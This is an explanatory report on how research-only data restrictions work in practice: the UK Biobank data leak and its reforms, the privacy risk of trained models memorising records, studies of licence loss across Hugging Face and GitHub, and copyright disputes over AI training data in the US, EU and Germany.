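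The Committee made nine recommendations, and UK Biobank's board accepted them all. Two deal directly with leaks. UK Biobank should block further downloads of participants' records, and it should have old copies deleted and audit the deletions. The Committee also called for an outside security review, a dedicated security team, a review of how UK Biobank approves and punishes researchers, and research into the risk of identification. The other three recommendations were that UK Biobank inform its board of incidents within 24 hours, be able to contact all participants on the same day, and reconsider how much risk to accept.

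An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considered the end of downloads the most important change, because the old arrangement was "built on trust". Deletion will be harder to enforce. The Committee wrote that the agreement allows UK Biobank to audit deletion, but the 2022 terms mention audits only where UK Biobank suspects a serious incident. An institution that had only ignored a reminder might argue that this was not a serious incident.

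### Reopening the platform

Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, first planned to reopen the platform with a strict limit on the size of files that researchers could take out. He told participants in April that this would severely limit anyone's ability to remove their data. The limit would have made it harder to take the whole dataset, but small files can also hold sensitive data. A yes-or-no answer about one disease for each of 500,000 people needs only 500,000 bits, or about 63 kilobytes, which is smaller than most photographs. A limit that lets researchers take out a harmless chart could also let them take out that file.

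UK Biobank then decided to control what the files contained. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) announced a phased reopening from September, in which researchers would at first be unable to download even their results. Staff would start checking a limited number of files by hand later in the year, and the automated system would follow by early 2027.

Researchers can return only if their institutions have completed the required training and annual reports and confirmed that they deleted the data from finished projects. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* also says that outside experts must confirm that the platform is secure and that the public bodies that supply health records must approve. The deletion rule shifts what Eisenberg calls the burden of inertia, because institutions that want access have to come forward and UK Biobank no longer has to pursue every one that has not replied.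 It still has to pursue those that have finished with UK Biobank and have no reason to answer.

The platform did not reopen in early September as researchers had hoped. On 22 October, Collins said that an independent cybersecurity firm had confirmed its security, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control NHS data (Caixin, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查*, 2026). The University of Manchester invited researchers to a session on 16 December about the "staged reopening" and what they will be able to take off the platform (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026). UK Biobank has stopped accepting applications for new projects and aims to resume in late 2026.

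The breach also affected policy beyond UK Biobank. The UK government promised Parliament new guidance on controlling research data, and published it in July as the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). The guidance focuses on the Five Safes framework, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026).

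### Can a trained model leave?

Someone checking a table can see whether it lists individual people. A trained model is harder to check, because its weights may or may not preserve parts of the records.

Suppose a researcher fits a straight line to predict blood pressure from age. If the data covers 500,000 people, the line shows a general trend and reveals almost nothing about any one of them. If it covers only two people of different ages, the best line passes exactly through both points, so anyone who has the line and knows their ages can work out their blood pressures.

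A large neural network has enough weights to learn general trends and also memorise some individual records, especially unusual ones that the trends do not predict well. If it has memorised a participant's medical history, someone might enter the few facts they know about that person and get the model to produce the rest. Removing names from the training data would not prevent this. Some simpler models store their training records directly. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, makes a prediction by looking up the most similar people in its training data, so anyone who exports the model usually exports the data with it.

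The Oversight Committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that people could prompt a model trained on UK Biobank participants' records to reproduce those records. It asked for an urgent review of the problem.

UK Biobank's existing policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, leaves researchers to decide whether the models they train can be shared. Researchers own these models and may share or license them, but they must return the weights to UK Biobank, which can offer them to other approved researchers. Before sharing a model with anyone else, they must consider whether it could reproduce participants' records, generate equivalent ones, or otherwise substitute for access to the data. If it could, UK Biobank treats sharing the model as sharing the data, which the agreement forbids.

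The policy is stricter for generative models, which it defines as models designed to produce data similar to their training data. A model that writes realistic medical histories of imaginary participants would seem to fail the test even if it had memorised nobody, because the policy covers synthetic records as well as real ones. A model that only estimates a person's risk of heart disease would more easily pass. But the researcher who wants to publish or sell the model is also the person who judges whether it is safe, and the policy does not prescribe a method for testing it. (Researchers have developed ways to look for traces of training data in a model, though a model that passes may still have memorised something.)

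A model that passes is also no longer bound by the limit on what the data can be used for. UK Biobank approves each project that uses its data, but its AI policy lets researchers license a suitable model on whatever terms they think reasonable, without requiring the new user to do health research. Suppose a university uses the data to build a model that predicts disease from a few measurements. The university could license it to an insurer that wants to set premiums, a purpose for which UK Biobank would not have let the insurer use the data itself. The participants' records might remain private, but the insurer would still be using what the researchers learned from them.

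The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC), which brings together data from long-running health studies, lets researchers bring AI models into its secure environment but not take any model out "under any circumstances" (UK LLC, 2025). It bans this because weights may contain participants' data. The rule covers everything from a straight-line fit to a large neural network, so it blocks many models that would reveal nothing. Researchers can't test a model on patients elsewhere or use it in a hospital, even if that was why they built it. UK LLC says it is still developing the policy.

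UK LLC also warns that a modern model may be able to predict many medical outcomes besides the one its makers had permission to study. Researchers must therefore develop and use the model only within their approved project, and UK LLC audits projects regularly to check. It can do this because the models stay in its environment. UK Biobank cannot monitor a model in the same way once a researcher has licensed it to somebody else.

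NIH releases its controlled-access human genomic data only to people it has approved. In 2025 it told researchers who use the data that they may not share generative AI models trained on it outside the approved group. The concern is again that such models can reveal their training data.

PhysioNet, an American repository of medical data, requires researchers to complete training and sign an agreement before they use its best-known collection, intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. It tells them to treat any model they derive from the records as sensitive, and to share it through PhysioNet under the same agreement as the original data. This resembles the UBMTA's rule on sharing modified cells. Other researchers who sign the agreement can use and test the model. But each of them then has a copy of the weights, which is as easy to pass on as the files that researchers downloaded from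 UK Biobank before 2024.

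## Do research-only terms on public datasets reach the companies that train on them?

UK Biobank has a list of the institutions that received its data, but the maker of a public dataset often doesn't, because anyone can download the files without signing an agreement. The restriction depends largely on a licence label beside the files. Audits of the main AI-sharing sites show that this label is usually lost when people build models and applications from the data. It is less certain that the companies using those models have done anything wrong, since US copyright law may have allowed the training without a licence.

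### How a restriction gets lost

Suppose the leaf laboratory adds pictures from gardening websites to its own and posts the collection on Hugging Face for noncommercial research only. The restriction might disappear like this:

1. The laboratory collects the gardening pictures without asking the photographers, so its licence can't give anyone permission to use them.
2. It explains the research-only condition in the description but selects "other" as the licence.
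3. A student downloads the files without logging in or signing anything. The laboratory doesn't know that she has them.
4. She trains a model. Nobody can tell from the weights alone which licence the photographs had.
5. She labels the model Apache-2.0, a licence that allows commercial use, because she uses it for all her code.
6. A programmer at a company checks the model's label, sees Apache-2.0 and puts the model in an app.

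A programmer who checks a model's licence label is more careful than many, but the label is not enough to show what terms cover the training data. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model that programs use to compare the meanings of sentences, has an Apache-2.0 label, and 1,656 applications on GitHub use it. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) looked up the 21 datasets listed as its training data. Nine had no declared licence, and another three had share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts the work to release the result on the same terms.

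Jewitt and colleagues use the term "licence laundering" for the loss or replacement of licence terms when datasets are used to train models and models are built into applications. Their definition includes cases where nobody is hiding anything, although the name suggests concealment.

### Following licences through 232,270 chains

To find out how common this is, Jewitt and colleagues started from the training data that publishers declare on Hugging Face, then searched GitHub for programs that load the resulting models. They counted each path from a dataset through a model to an application as one chain, and found 232,270 chains connecting 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications.

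In 62.3 per cent of the chains, the dataset, model or application had no declared licence. Some of these chains lacked a licence only on the application, which is not evidence about the data. Where the dataset had no licence, 88.8 per cent of the chains led to a model with a definite licence. Copyright applies by default, so a missing licence means the owner has not given permission to use the data.

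A few popular datasets account for most of these cases. The top tenth of unlicensed datasets produced 89.5 per cent of the cases in which a model trained on unlicensed data was given a definite licence. Jewitt and colleagues include ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in this group. It was used to train 243 models, 208 of them with a declared licence, and 1,709 applications use its models.

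The remaining 87,639 chains had a recognised licence at every stage. Permissive licences, which allow almost any use if people keep the required notices, carried through from dataset to application in 95.1 per cent of cases. Each category of licence with stronger conditions did so in fewer than 7 per cent of cases. Share-alike terms, for example, reached the application in 739 of 15,678 chains. When a restrictive licence disappeared, a permissive one usually replaced it.

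Licence terms were lost mostly when someone trained a model on a dataset. Among the fully licensed chains, 23.9 per cent lost a category of terms only between dataset and model, 5.5 per cent only between model and application, and 8.1 per cent at both points. A company that compares only its own licence with the model's would therefore miss most of these losses.

The clearest example is wukong100m, whose licence prohibits commercial use and derivatives. Jewitt and colleagues found 89 models trained on it, none of which carried its terms.

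### What the percentages leave out

Counting chains gives more weight to models with many datasets and applications. With 21 datasets and 1,656 applications, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone could account for as many as 34,776 chains, or 15 per cent of the total. One publisher's choice of label can therefore change the results substantially. The applications are also public code, much of which may have no commercial purpose, so the study doesn't show how many companies used restricted data.

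Only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and Jewitt and colleagues drew their sample from the popular ones. Publishers who disclose their data may be more or less careful about licences than the rest. Jewitt and colleagues compared licence labels, which can be wrong, and did not examine anyone's legal rights. An application can appear to preserve a dataset's terms just because its programmer happened to choose the same licence.

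The study is weakest on noncommercial and research-only terms. It groups noncommercial licences with no-derivatives licences, some of which allow commercial use. It treats vague labels such as "other" as no licence, and it excludes 32,161 chains with licence names the researchers could not classify, mostly custom or ambiguous ones. A university's own research-only terms could easily be counted as no licence or excluded.

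An earlier audit did separate noncommercial licences. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, reported how often the next item in the chain kept the same type of licence:

| Type of licence | Kept from dataset to model | Kept from model to application |
|---|---|---|
| Noncommercial | 20.7% | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Permissive | 82.8% | 91.9% |

If the two noncommercial rates applied independently to the same chains, about 1.4 per cent of chains that start with a noncommercial dataset would keep the restriction to the end (0.207 × 0.067). This is only a rough illustration, because the two rates come from different sets of links.

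The 2025 audit's headline figure is harder to interpret. Jewitt and colleagues concluded that 35.5 per cent of links between models and applications broke the model's licence. Licences written for AI models, many of which prohibit listed uses, accounted for 84.9 per cent of these conflicts, and noncommercial models in permissively licensed applications for 7.0 per cent. When the researchers applied a set of European Union compatibility rules instead of their own, the overall rate fell to 3.2 per cent. They consider the EU rules inadequate because they don't cover the AI-specific licences.

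Some mismatches at this stage may also not be violations. The researchers identified applications by finding code that loads a model by name. Such code may download the weights from Hugging Face when it runs, without storing them in its own repository. A permissive licence on the repository may then cover only the programmer's code, which the programmer is free to license. The model's noncommercial terms would still apply to the model, but a company that read only the repository's licence would not know about them.

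### Carelessness or evasion?

People also fail to pass on permissive licences, though they have little reason to avoid the terms. These licences still require anyone who passes on the work to include the licence text and copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 28,724 supply chains with permissive labels at every stage and found that 96.5 per cent of the datasets and 95.8 per cent of the models lacked the full licence text.

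Where a dataset had both the text and a notice, only 27.59 per cent of the models trained on it kept the notice. Among applications, 5.75 per cent kept the notice of a properly documented model. Copying a notice takes almost no effort and would not have stopped anyone from selling a product, so habit seems a better explanation than evasion for many of the losses, including some of the noncommercial ones.

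On GitHub, 74.2 per cent of the applications in these chains had both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 2.3 per cent of datasets and 3.2 per cent of models on Hugging Face. Programmers have had decades to develop tools and conventions for software licences. Most of those tools track dependencies between programs and can't trace a dataset on one site into a model and then into an application on another.

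Licence information is often missing or wrong before anyone trains on a dataset. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre and colleagues traced popular datasets back to their original sources. Hugging Face and GitHub listed no licence for more than 70 per cent of them. Of the Hugging Face licences they analysed, 66 per cent were in a different use category from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often a more permissive one. The researchers found many of the missing licences by checking the original sources, which cut the share of datasets with no specified licence from over 72 per cent to 30 per cent.

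Kim and colleagues argue that that search should continue through the whole life of a dataset. According to Jewitt and colleagues' summary of their work, checking a single licence is not enough because rights and obligations can disappear each time someone redistributes the material.

A publisher can also check the dataset licences for its users. *CHECKPOINTS NOTICE* (2024), from the South Korean internet company NAVER, accompanies the weights of its computer vision model MASt3R. The notice requires anyone using the weights to follow the licences of the datasets used to train the model, and it reproduces terms that limit one dataset to noncommercial purposes. A company that reads the notice at least knows what the dataset makers wanted, but it remains an open question whether the company would have to obey those terms without NAVER's notice.

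### When a new label is not a breach

The word "laundering" implies that the old terms should have stayed in force, and for a plain copy they generally should. Someone who reposts another person's photographs under a more permissive licence can't grant rights they don't own, so the new licence doesn't help a company that relies on it.

It is unclear whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data. If it doesn't, the model's maker may be free to choose another licence for it.

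The wukong100m example shows how little we can learn from a model's licence label. The dataset's terms prohibit derivatives. If the 89 models are derivatives, their makers should not have published them under any licence, including the dataset's own. If they are not derivatives, the makers had no duty to pass on the terms. We would expect no matching labels in either case.

Training also copies the data, which could infringe copyright even if the finished model contains none of it. In the United States, whether it infringes depends mainly on fair use. If the copying is fair use, the developer needs no licence and can ignore a noncommercial condition that rests only on copyright. If it isn't, a noncommercial licence doesn't permit training for a commercial purpose.

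Courts decide fair use case by case, and Jewitt and colleagues note that 2025 rulings on AI training in suits against Meta and Ross Intelligence had different outcomes. They consider the law more settled when someone distributes an application that contains a model, because courts have enforced the conditions of open-source software licences.

If the student had promised the laboratory that any model she trained would stay noncommercial, publishing it under Apache-2.0 would break her contract even if copyright allowed the training. An audit of labels can't tell these cases apart, so its results measure how rarely information about the terms reaches the next user, not how often anyone broke the law.

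### The charge of "data laundering"

Critics use the similar phrase "data laundering" when a university or nonprofit collects copyrighted material, which it can defend as research, and a company then uses the collection to build a product. The company gets the data without having to defend the original collection. This can happen even if the data carries no label. The charge has come up under EU law in litigation over the German nonprofit LAION's image dataset, and in the United States it is an argument about fair use.

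The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report gives the critics some support. The Office thought noncommercial research was likely to be fair use if people could not use the resulting model to reproduce parts of the works. It thought copying from pirate sources to generate competing content was unlikely to be fair use when a licence was reasonably available. The Office would also consider financial ties, so a company probably could not gain a research defence by paying a university to collect the data.

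If a university publishes a dataset for other scientists and an unconnected company downloads it years later, the arrangement is harder to call laundering. The university may have had no commercial purpose. But the company makes its own copies, so a court would have to judge its use separately, and the university's good reasons for copying the pictures wouldn't automatically apply to the company.

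*Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the Houston Law Review, argues that companies do not need a university's involvement to claim fair use. It traces AI training to university research and argues that companies and universities train for the same purpose, to develop and improve AI, so the purpose favours fair use for companies too. But courts also consider whether the result competes with the original works, and a company's product may do so even when a professor's experiment does not.

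The way a developer gets its data can matter even if the training is lawful. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the permissive MIT licence although the books' copyright holders had granted no such rights. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents copyright holders, forced its withdrawal in 2023. Jewitt and colleagues quote the group as wanting to stop AI from becoming "an opportunity to launder copyright infringement".

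In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. An MIT license label on the books could not have protected a developer from such a claim, because the person who applied it did not own the copyrights.

### Stanford's car photographs

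A dispute over car photographs is testing how far a university's research purpose extends. EVOX Productions photographs new car models and licenses the pictures to the motor industry. According to its *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), Stanford researchers gathered its images from the internet without permission, used them to develop a computer program and then put 11,364 of them on a Stanford website. A second set of 225 images, part of what became known as the Stanford Cars dataset, was still available there in January 2023.

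The complaint lists nine other sites that later offered the second set, including Kaggle, Academic Torrents and a service run by the Chinese company Baidu. Taking down Stanford's own link would not remove these copies. EVOX argues that Stanford could easily have prevented the problem by putting the pictures behind a password.

EVOX Productions' main example of commercial use is Sighthound, which sells software for reading number plates. Sighthound had stated publicly that its model beat earlier methods after being fine-tuned on Stanford Cars. This shows that the company trained on the dataset, but not that it put the same model into a product. EVOX also alleges more generally that others used its pictures to develop commercial products.

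EVOX sued Stanford and three other universities on 31 December 2024, according to *Stanford University sued for copyright infringement* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. The claims against the other three did not go forward. In July 2025 the court let EVOX proceed with its claim that Stanford itself had infringed copyright by copying, distributing and displaying the images. It dismissed a claim that Stanford was responsible for other people's infringement but allowed EVOX to rewrite it, as BYU Copyright Blog's *The Race Isn't Over* explains. The rewritten complaint added the argument about passwords.

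Stanford's answer in March 2026 relied on fair use and the dataset's academic purpose. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Was ImageNet offered illegally?* (2026) describes the case as a challenge to ImageNet, although the complaint names Stanford Cars and mentions ImageNet only in the web addresses of the first set. The blog's author, who also wrote the Houston Law Review article, thinks the research purpose should count strongly in Stanford's favour.

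The judge, however, found that Stanford's fair-use arguments did not apply at that early stage. EVOX's complaint is mainly about giving the pictures to everyone else, though it had not conceded that building a dataset, training a model or publishing papers was fair use. If courts distinguish between using pictures and distributing them, a university might be allowed to train on photographs but not to publish them so that other scientists can check the results. The parties were due to start arguing in December 2026 over whether the judge can decide the case without a trial.

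EVOX had not agreed to research use. A research-only label on the dataset might have helped Stanford show what it intended, but it could not have given Sighthound or anyone else permission to copy EVOX's pictures.

### Video datasets for academic use

Microsoft (2022) released HD-VILA-100M, a video dataset that lists the addresses of about three million YouTube videos instead of distributing other people's work. It also includes subtitle text and the start and end times that divide the videos into roughly 100 million clips. Anyone who wants to train on the clips has to get the videos from YouTube.

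Three YouTube creators accuse Snap, the company behind Snapchat, of training on a research-only dataset for commercial purposes. Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) quotes Microsoft's terms for the data, which allow noncommercial research, even by a company or with a company's money. The terms also say that "you may not use the Data or any Results in any commercial offering", and they prohibit using either to improve a product. The restriction therefore depends on the purpose, not on who the user is. Because the terms cover results as well as data, they are meant to apply beyond the dataset, perhaps even to a trained model.

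Snap made its Panda-70M dataset from HD-VILA-100M and kept the research-only restriction. According to the dataset's page (Chen, Siarohin and colleagues, 2024, *Panda-70M*), Snap offers it for noncommercial research only, and users must follow the licence of the original video samples. The creators complain that Snap ignored the research-only restriction in its own business.

The Hugging Face user teowu posted a file called hdvila100m.zip in *hd-vila-meta* under an Apache-2.0 licence. If the file is what its name suggests, a company could get Microsoft's list there without seeing the research-only condition. The company would have no contract with Microsoft, and copyright doesn't generally protect facts such as a video's address or a clip's start time, so Microsoft might have little basis for enforcing its terms.

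The claim against Snap is different and comes from the creators, not Microsoft. It relies on a US law against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. YouTube lets people watch videos but blocks most attempts to download the files. Ted Entertainment alleges that Snap used a downloading program and kept changing its internet addresses so that YouTube would not block it.

This claim about bypassing protections doesn't require the creators to prove that Snap broke Microsoft's terms or that training infringed their copyright. It also doesn't require registration with the Copyright Office, which most YouTube videos lack. The research-only terms serve as evidence that Snap knew the dataset was not meant for products. Transfer agreements played a similar part in most of the lawsuits that Bubela and colleagues found.

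The complaint's evidence of commercial use is mostly indirect. It describes Snapchat's AI image features and Snap's financial interest in better ones, from which the creators infer that the company trained on the videos to improve its products. In August 2026 Judge André Birotte ruled that Snap must face the claims, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026). The creators still have to prove what Snap did.

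Other judges have since let similar suits over YouTube videos go ahead. One found it plausible that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had bypassed at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) reported in October that Apple must also defend such a claim. The video-generation company Runway must too, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

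Creators who sue over training data have much less evidence when a company never publishes its sources. Amazon asked a Seattle court to dismiss a suit over its video model Nova Reel, arguing that the creators had not linked it to certain datasets and that their claims were therefore "entirely speculative" (Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*). Snap, by contrast, had publicly named HD-VILA-100M as the source of Panda-70M, and the creators could look up their own videos in both datasets.

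## What do the EU's text and data mining exceptions allow?

The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/790*) contains two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text and data to produce information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 allows universities and similar bodies to copy works to mine them for scientific research. Article 4 allows anyone, including a company, to copy works for mining unless the rightsholder has opted out. The US has no equivalent legislated exceptions, so American companies that train on copyrighted pictures without a licence usually have to argue fair use case by case.

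Both articles permit copying that would otherwise infringe copyright. Neither restricts what people do with the results, so a company may still obtain a dataset that a university built under the research exception.

### Who may mine, and on what terms

Mining needs an exception because a computer usually has to copy a work before analysing it. The directive sets out what each member state's law must allow. Germany, for example, implemented Article 3 in section 60d of its copyright act and Article 4 in section 44b. Britain has had a separate exception since 2014, in section 29A of its *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*.

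| | Article 3 | Article 4 | UK section 29A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may copy? | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives | Anyone | Anyone |
| For what purpose? | Mining for scientific research | Any mining | Analysis solely for noncommercial research |
| Can the rightsholder opt out? | No | Yes | No |
| How long may the user keep the copies? | As long as research needs them, stored securely | As long as the mining needs them | No set limit, but only for the original purpose |
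| Can a contract forbid the copying? | No | Yes | No |

All three exceptions require lawful access to the work. Under the directive, a subscription, an open-access licence or free availability online is enough. A university that has not subscribed to a journal can't use Article 3 to demand a copy. Publishers may also protect their servers with proportionate measures, such as checking that a user is logged in. If a technical lock prevents mining that the directive allows, the publisher is supposed to make the mining possible, and the member state has to act if it does not.

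Suppose a publisher sells the same journal to a university and a drug company, and both contracts ban mining. The university can still mine the journal for research, because Article 7 makes contract terms that conflict with Article 3 unenforceable. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that publishers cannot use the lawful access requirement to reimpose the ban through their subscription terms. Article 7 does not protect Article 4 in the same way, so the ban still binds the drug company.

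In *Articles 3-4*, a guide presenting the views of the library association LIBER and the campaign group Communia, White and Bogataj Jančič consider the right to keep copies the main difference between the two exceptions. Researchers need to keep the original material so that others can check their results. A company relying on Article 4 has to delete its copies once it no longer needs them for mining, but it is hard to say when that is if the company trains a new version of its model every few months.

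Article 4 makes an exception to the special rights that EU law gives over computer programs, but Article 3 does not mention those rights. A university that wants to mine source code may therefore have to rely on Article 4 and respect opt-outs.

A photographer who opts out under Article 4 puts her pictures under something close to a research-only restriction. Research organisations can still mine them, but a company needs her permission. Her opt-out rests on copyright, so it applies even to companies that have never agreed to any terms. It also shifts what Eisenberg calls the burden of inertia, because companies may mine the pictures without asking until she opts out. After that they have to ask her, though she still has to find out whether they mined the pictures without asking.

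### When a company controls the research body

The directive defines a research organisation as a university, research institute or other body whose main goal is research, or teaching that includes research. It must be nonprofit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. Hospitals that do research can qualify. A company's own laboratory generally can't, even if it publishes all its findings.

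Under the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a university can still use the exception when it partners with a company, and may even rely on the company to do the mining. The Second Circuit used similar reasoning when it let schools have FedEx do their noncommercial copying.

A body loses the exception if a company has decisive influence over it and can get preferential access to its results. For example, if a seed company controls a nonprofit institute and receives its datasets six months before anyone else, the institute is not a research organisation under the directive. It must rely on Article 4 or get a licence to copy the works it mines. If the company were only a donor with no control over the institute, this rule would not apply, even with early access.

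The institute would have a better case if it gave its datasets to everyone on the same day, because the controlling company would then have no advantage over its competitors. The recitals are slightly stricter than the definition. They exclude bodies in which a company's control "could result in preferential access", so the institute might also need rules that prevent such access.

This rule only partly addresses the charge of "data laundering". A company can't set up a captive research institute, have it copy under Article 3 and keep the results to itself. But the institute can comply by publishing its data openly, which makes the data available to every company.

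### Britain's limits on the copy

Section 29A depends on the purpose of the research, whereas Article 3 also depends on who is doing it. Section 29A therefore covers a company's noncommercial study but not a university's commercial one. The University of Sheffield tells researchers in *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* that the exception does not cover mining for direct or indirect profit.

The British rule also restricts what happens to the copy afterwards. Transferring it to anyone else, including another academic, or using it for another purpose infringes copyright unless the copyright owner authorises it. If somebody sells or rents out the copy, or offers to, the law treats it as an infringing copy for that transaction, and from then on if the transaction itself infringes copyright.

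Suppose a professor copies 50,000 articles to study how plant diseases spread, and later founds a company to sell a disease forecast. She can't take the articles to the company or use the university's copies to develop the product. But she may be able to take what she learned. The University of Sheffield says researchers can normally publish their code and findings, such as how often certain words appear.

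The law firm Mills & Reeve wrote when the exception was new that it might be possible to use the results commercially. It added that, under government guidance, researchers should be "scrupulous" in assessing whether their original purpose was solely noncommercial. The exception probably never covered the professor if she was already planning the company when she copied the articles. If she had the idea years later, her original copying was lawful and she can use her findings.

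Section 29A thus resembles the UBMTA, which restricts how biologists use the cells but not how they use what they learn from them. The directive has no equivalent ban on transferring copies made under Article 3. Researchers must store the copies securely and may keep them for scientific research. But Article 3 permits only copying works and extracting data, so a university can't rely on it to publish the works it has mined. An older exception may cover sharing works with colleagues for peer review or joint research.

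### Following one photograph

Suppose a photographer posts a captioned picture of a blighted leaf on her website. A German nonprofit downloads it, uses software to check that the caption matches the picture, and deletes its copy. It then publishes a dataset containing the picture's web address and caption. A company follows the link and downloads the picture to train a plant-disease app.

| What happens | Does it copy the picture? | What makes it lawful? |
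|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit downloads the picture | Yes | Article 3, or Article 4 if the photographer has not opted out |
| The nonprofit publishes the link and caption | No | Nothing needed for the picture, since it is freely available on her site |
| The company downloads the picture and trains on it | Yes, it makes new copies | Article 4 if she has not opted out, or a licence |

Article 3, the nonprofit's research exception, covers only copies made by research organisations and cultural institutions, so it doesn't cover the company's copy. The company needs Article 4, which means it has to check for an opt-out when it downloads the picture. If the photographer opted out after the nonprofit copied the picture, the company's copy is unlawful even though the nonprofit's was lawful. If she has taken the picture down, the company can't download it from the link.

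If the nonprofit had put the picture itself in the dataset, neither exception would cover offering it to the public, and the photographer could sue the nonprofit. The company would still need its own legal basis for copying the file. But it would get the file from the nonprofit's server and might never see the opt-out on the photographer's site. Removing the picture from her site also wouldn't stop further downloads. It is doubtful whether the company would have lawful access to a file that the nonprofit had no right to publish.

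Each new user of a dataset of links must therefore go back to the source, much as scientists under the UBMTA must refer requests for cells to the original provider. The provider of cells, however, knows who is asking. A website may record a visit from an unfamiliar computer, but the photographer is unlikely to learn that the visitor was building a dataset or an app.

### Robert Kneschke's photograph

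A German court case has very similar facts. LAION, a nonprofit association, published a free dataset of 5.85 billion links to images, each with a description. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a picture agency trade body's translation of the court's press release, LAION took the links and descriptions from an American dataset, downloaded the images and used software to remove those whose descriptions didn't match. It published the remaining links and descriptions but not the images.

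In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a preview of a picture by Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued for an injunction over the copy LAION made, not over anything companies later did with the link to the picture.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the suit against LAION in September 2024 under the research exception. As the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains, the court accepted that building a dataset for training AI can be scientific research in itself. The exception applied even though LAION had no research project of its own for the data and companies could also use it.

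The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. It agreed that LAION was doing research, because building the dataset was a methodical, verifiable process aimed at producing future knowledge. The possibility that others would use the dataset commercially did not change this. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, the court reasoned that an open-source approach makes data available to everybody, including commercial AI developers. LAION also had no commercial purpose of its own, since it was a nonprofit under its statutes and gave the dataset away.

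The appeal court thus judged LAION's copying by LAION's own purpose, regardless of later users' purposes. A research organisation does not have to put a research-only restriction on its dataset to stay covered by the exception. But the ruling didn't give companies permission to download the images. Like the company with the leaf picture, they would have to justify their own copies.

The appeal court also held that LAION could rely on the general exception, because checking a picture against its description is text and data mining. That exception applies only if the rightsholder has not opted out, so the agency's ban on bots mattered. Under German law, an opt-out for online works must be machine-readable, because reading the terms by hand would be impractical. At one second per link, a person would need about 185 years to read the terms for all 5.85 billion of LAION's links.

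The two Hamburg courts disagreed over whether an opt-out could be written in ordinary English. The Regional Court thought that it generally could, though it did not have to decide the question. The Higher Regional Court held that a program must be able to interpret the opt-out and act on it, not just detect the text. The agency's terms did not expressly mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to infer that the ban on bots and scraping covered mining. Kneschke had not shown that software could do this in 2021.

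The directive's recitals give Kneschke some support, because they list a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable ways to opt out. The appeal court's approach also makes an opt-out's validity depend on when the copying took place. Language models can now read website terms easily, so a sentence that failed as an opt-out in 2021 might work today. A company that follows one of LAION's links today can't assume that the photographer's old wording is still ineffective.

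Even a perfect opt-out would not have helped Kneschke against LAION, because rightsholders can't opt out of the research exception. To win, he has to defeat both of LAION's defences. He argues that neither applies and has appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

The Federal Court scheduled its hearing for 3 September 2026. Six days later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) described the court as poised to refer the case to the EU's top court, with questions about text and data mining, machine-readable opt-outs and research exemptions. *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026) says the German court will give its decision on 17 December. That decision may therefore be a list of questions for the EU court, in which case Kneschke will probably wait more than a year for a final answer.

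### Advocate General Szpunar on training

The Hamburg appeal court did not decide whether training a generative model is itself text and data mining, because it only needed to consider LAION's comparison of pictures with descriptions. But Hogan Lovells reports that the court rejected the idea that the exceptions do not cover copying for AI training.

Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general at the Court of Justice of the European Union, went further in an opinion on 3 November 2026. Advocates general advise the court's judges before they decide a case. The opinion concerned the first case about generative AI to reach the court, in which Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, accuses Google of using its news articles to train the models behind the chatbot Gemini and to answer users' questions.

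*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the publisher's only detailed example. One of the publisher's sites reported a singer's plan to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, the chatbot described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article. An answer with invented details is weak evidence that Google copied the article, and Szpunar thought the answer did not appear to infringe.

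Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training. He gave two reasons, according to the court's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). First, nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Second, the publisher was relying on a special right that covers only the online use of press articles, and he did not consider training an online use.

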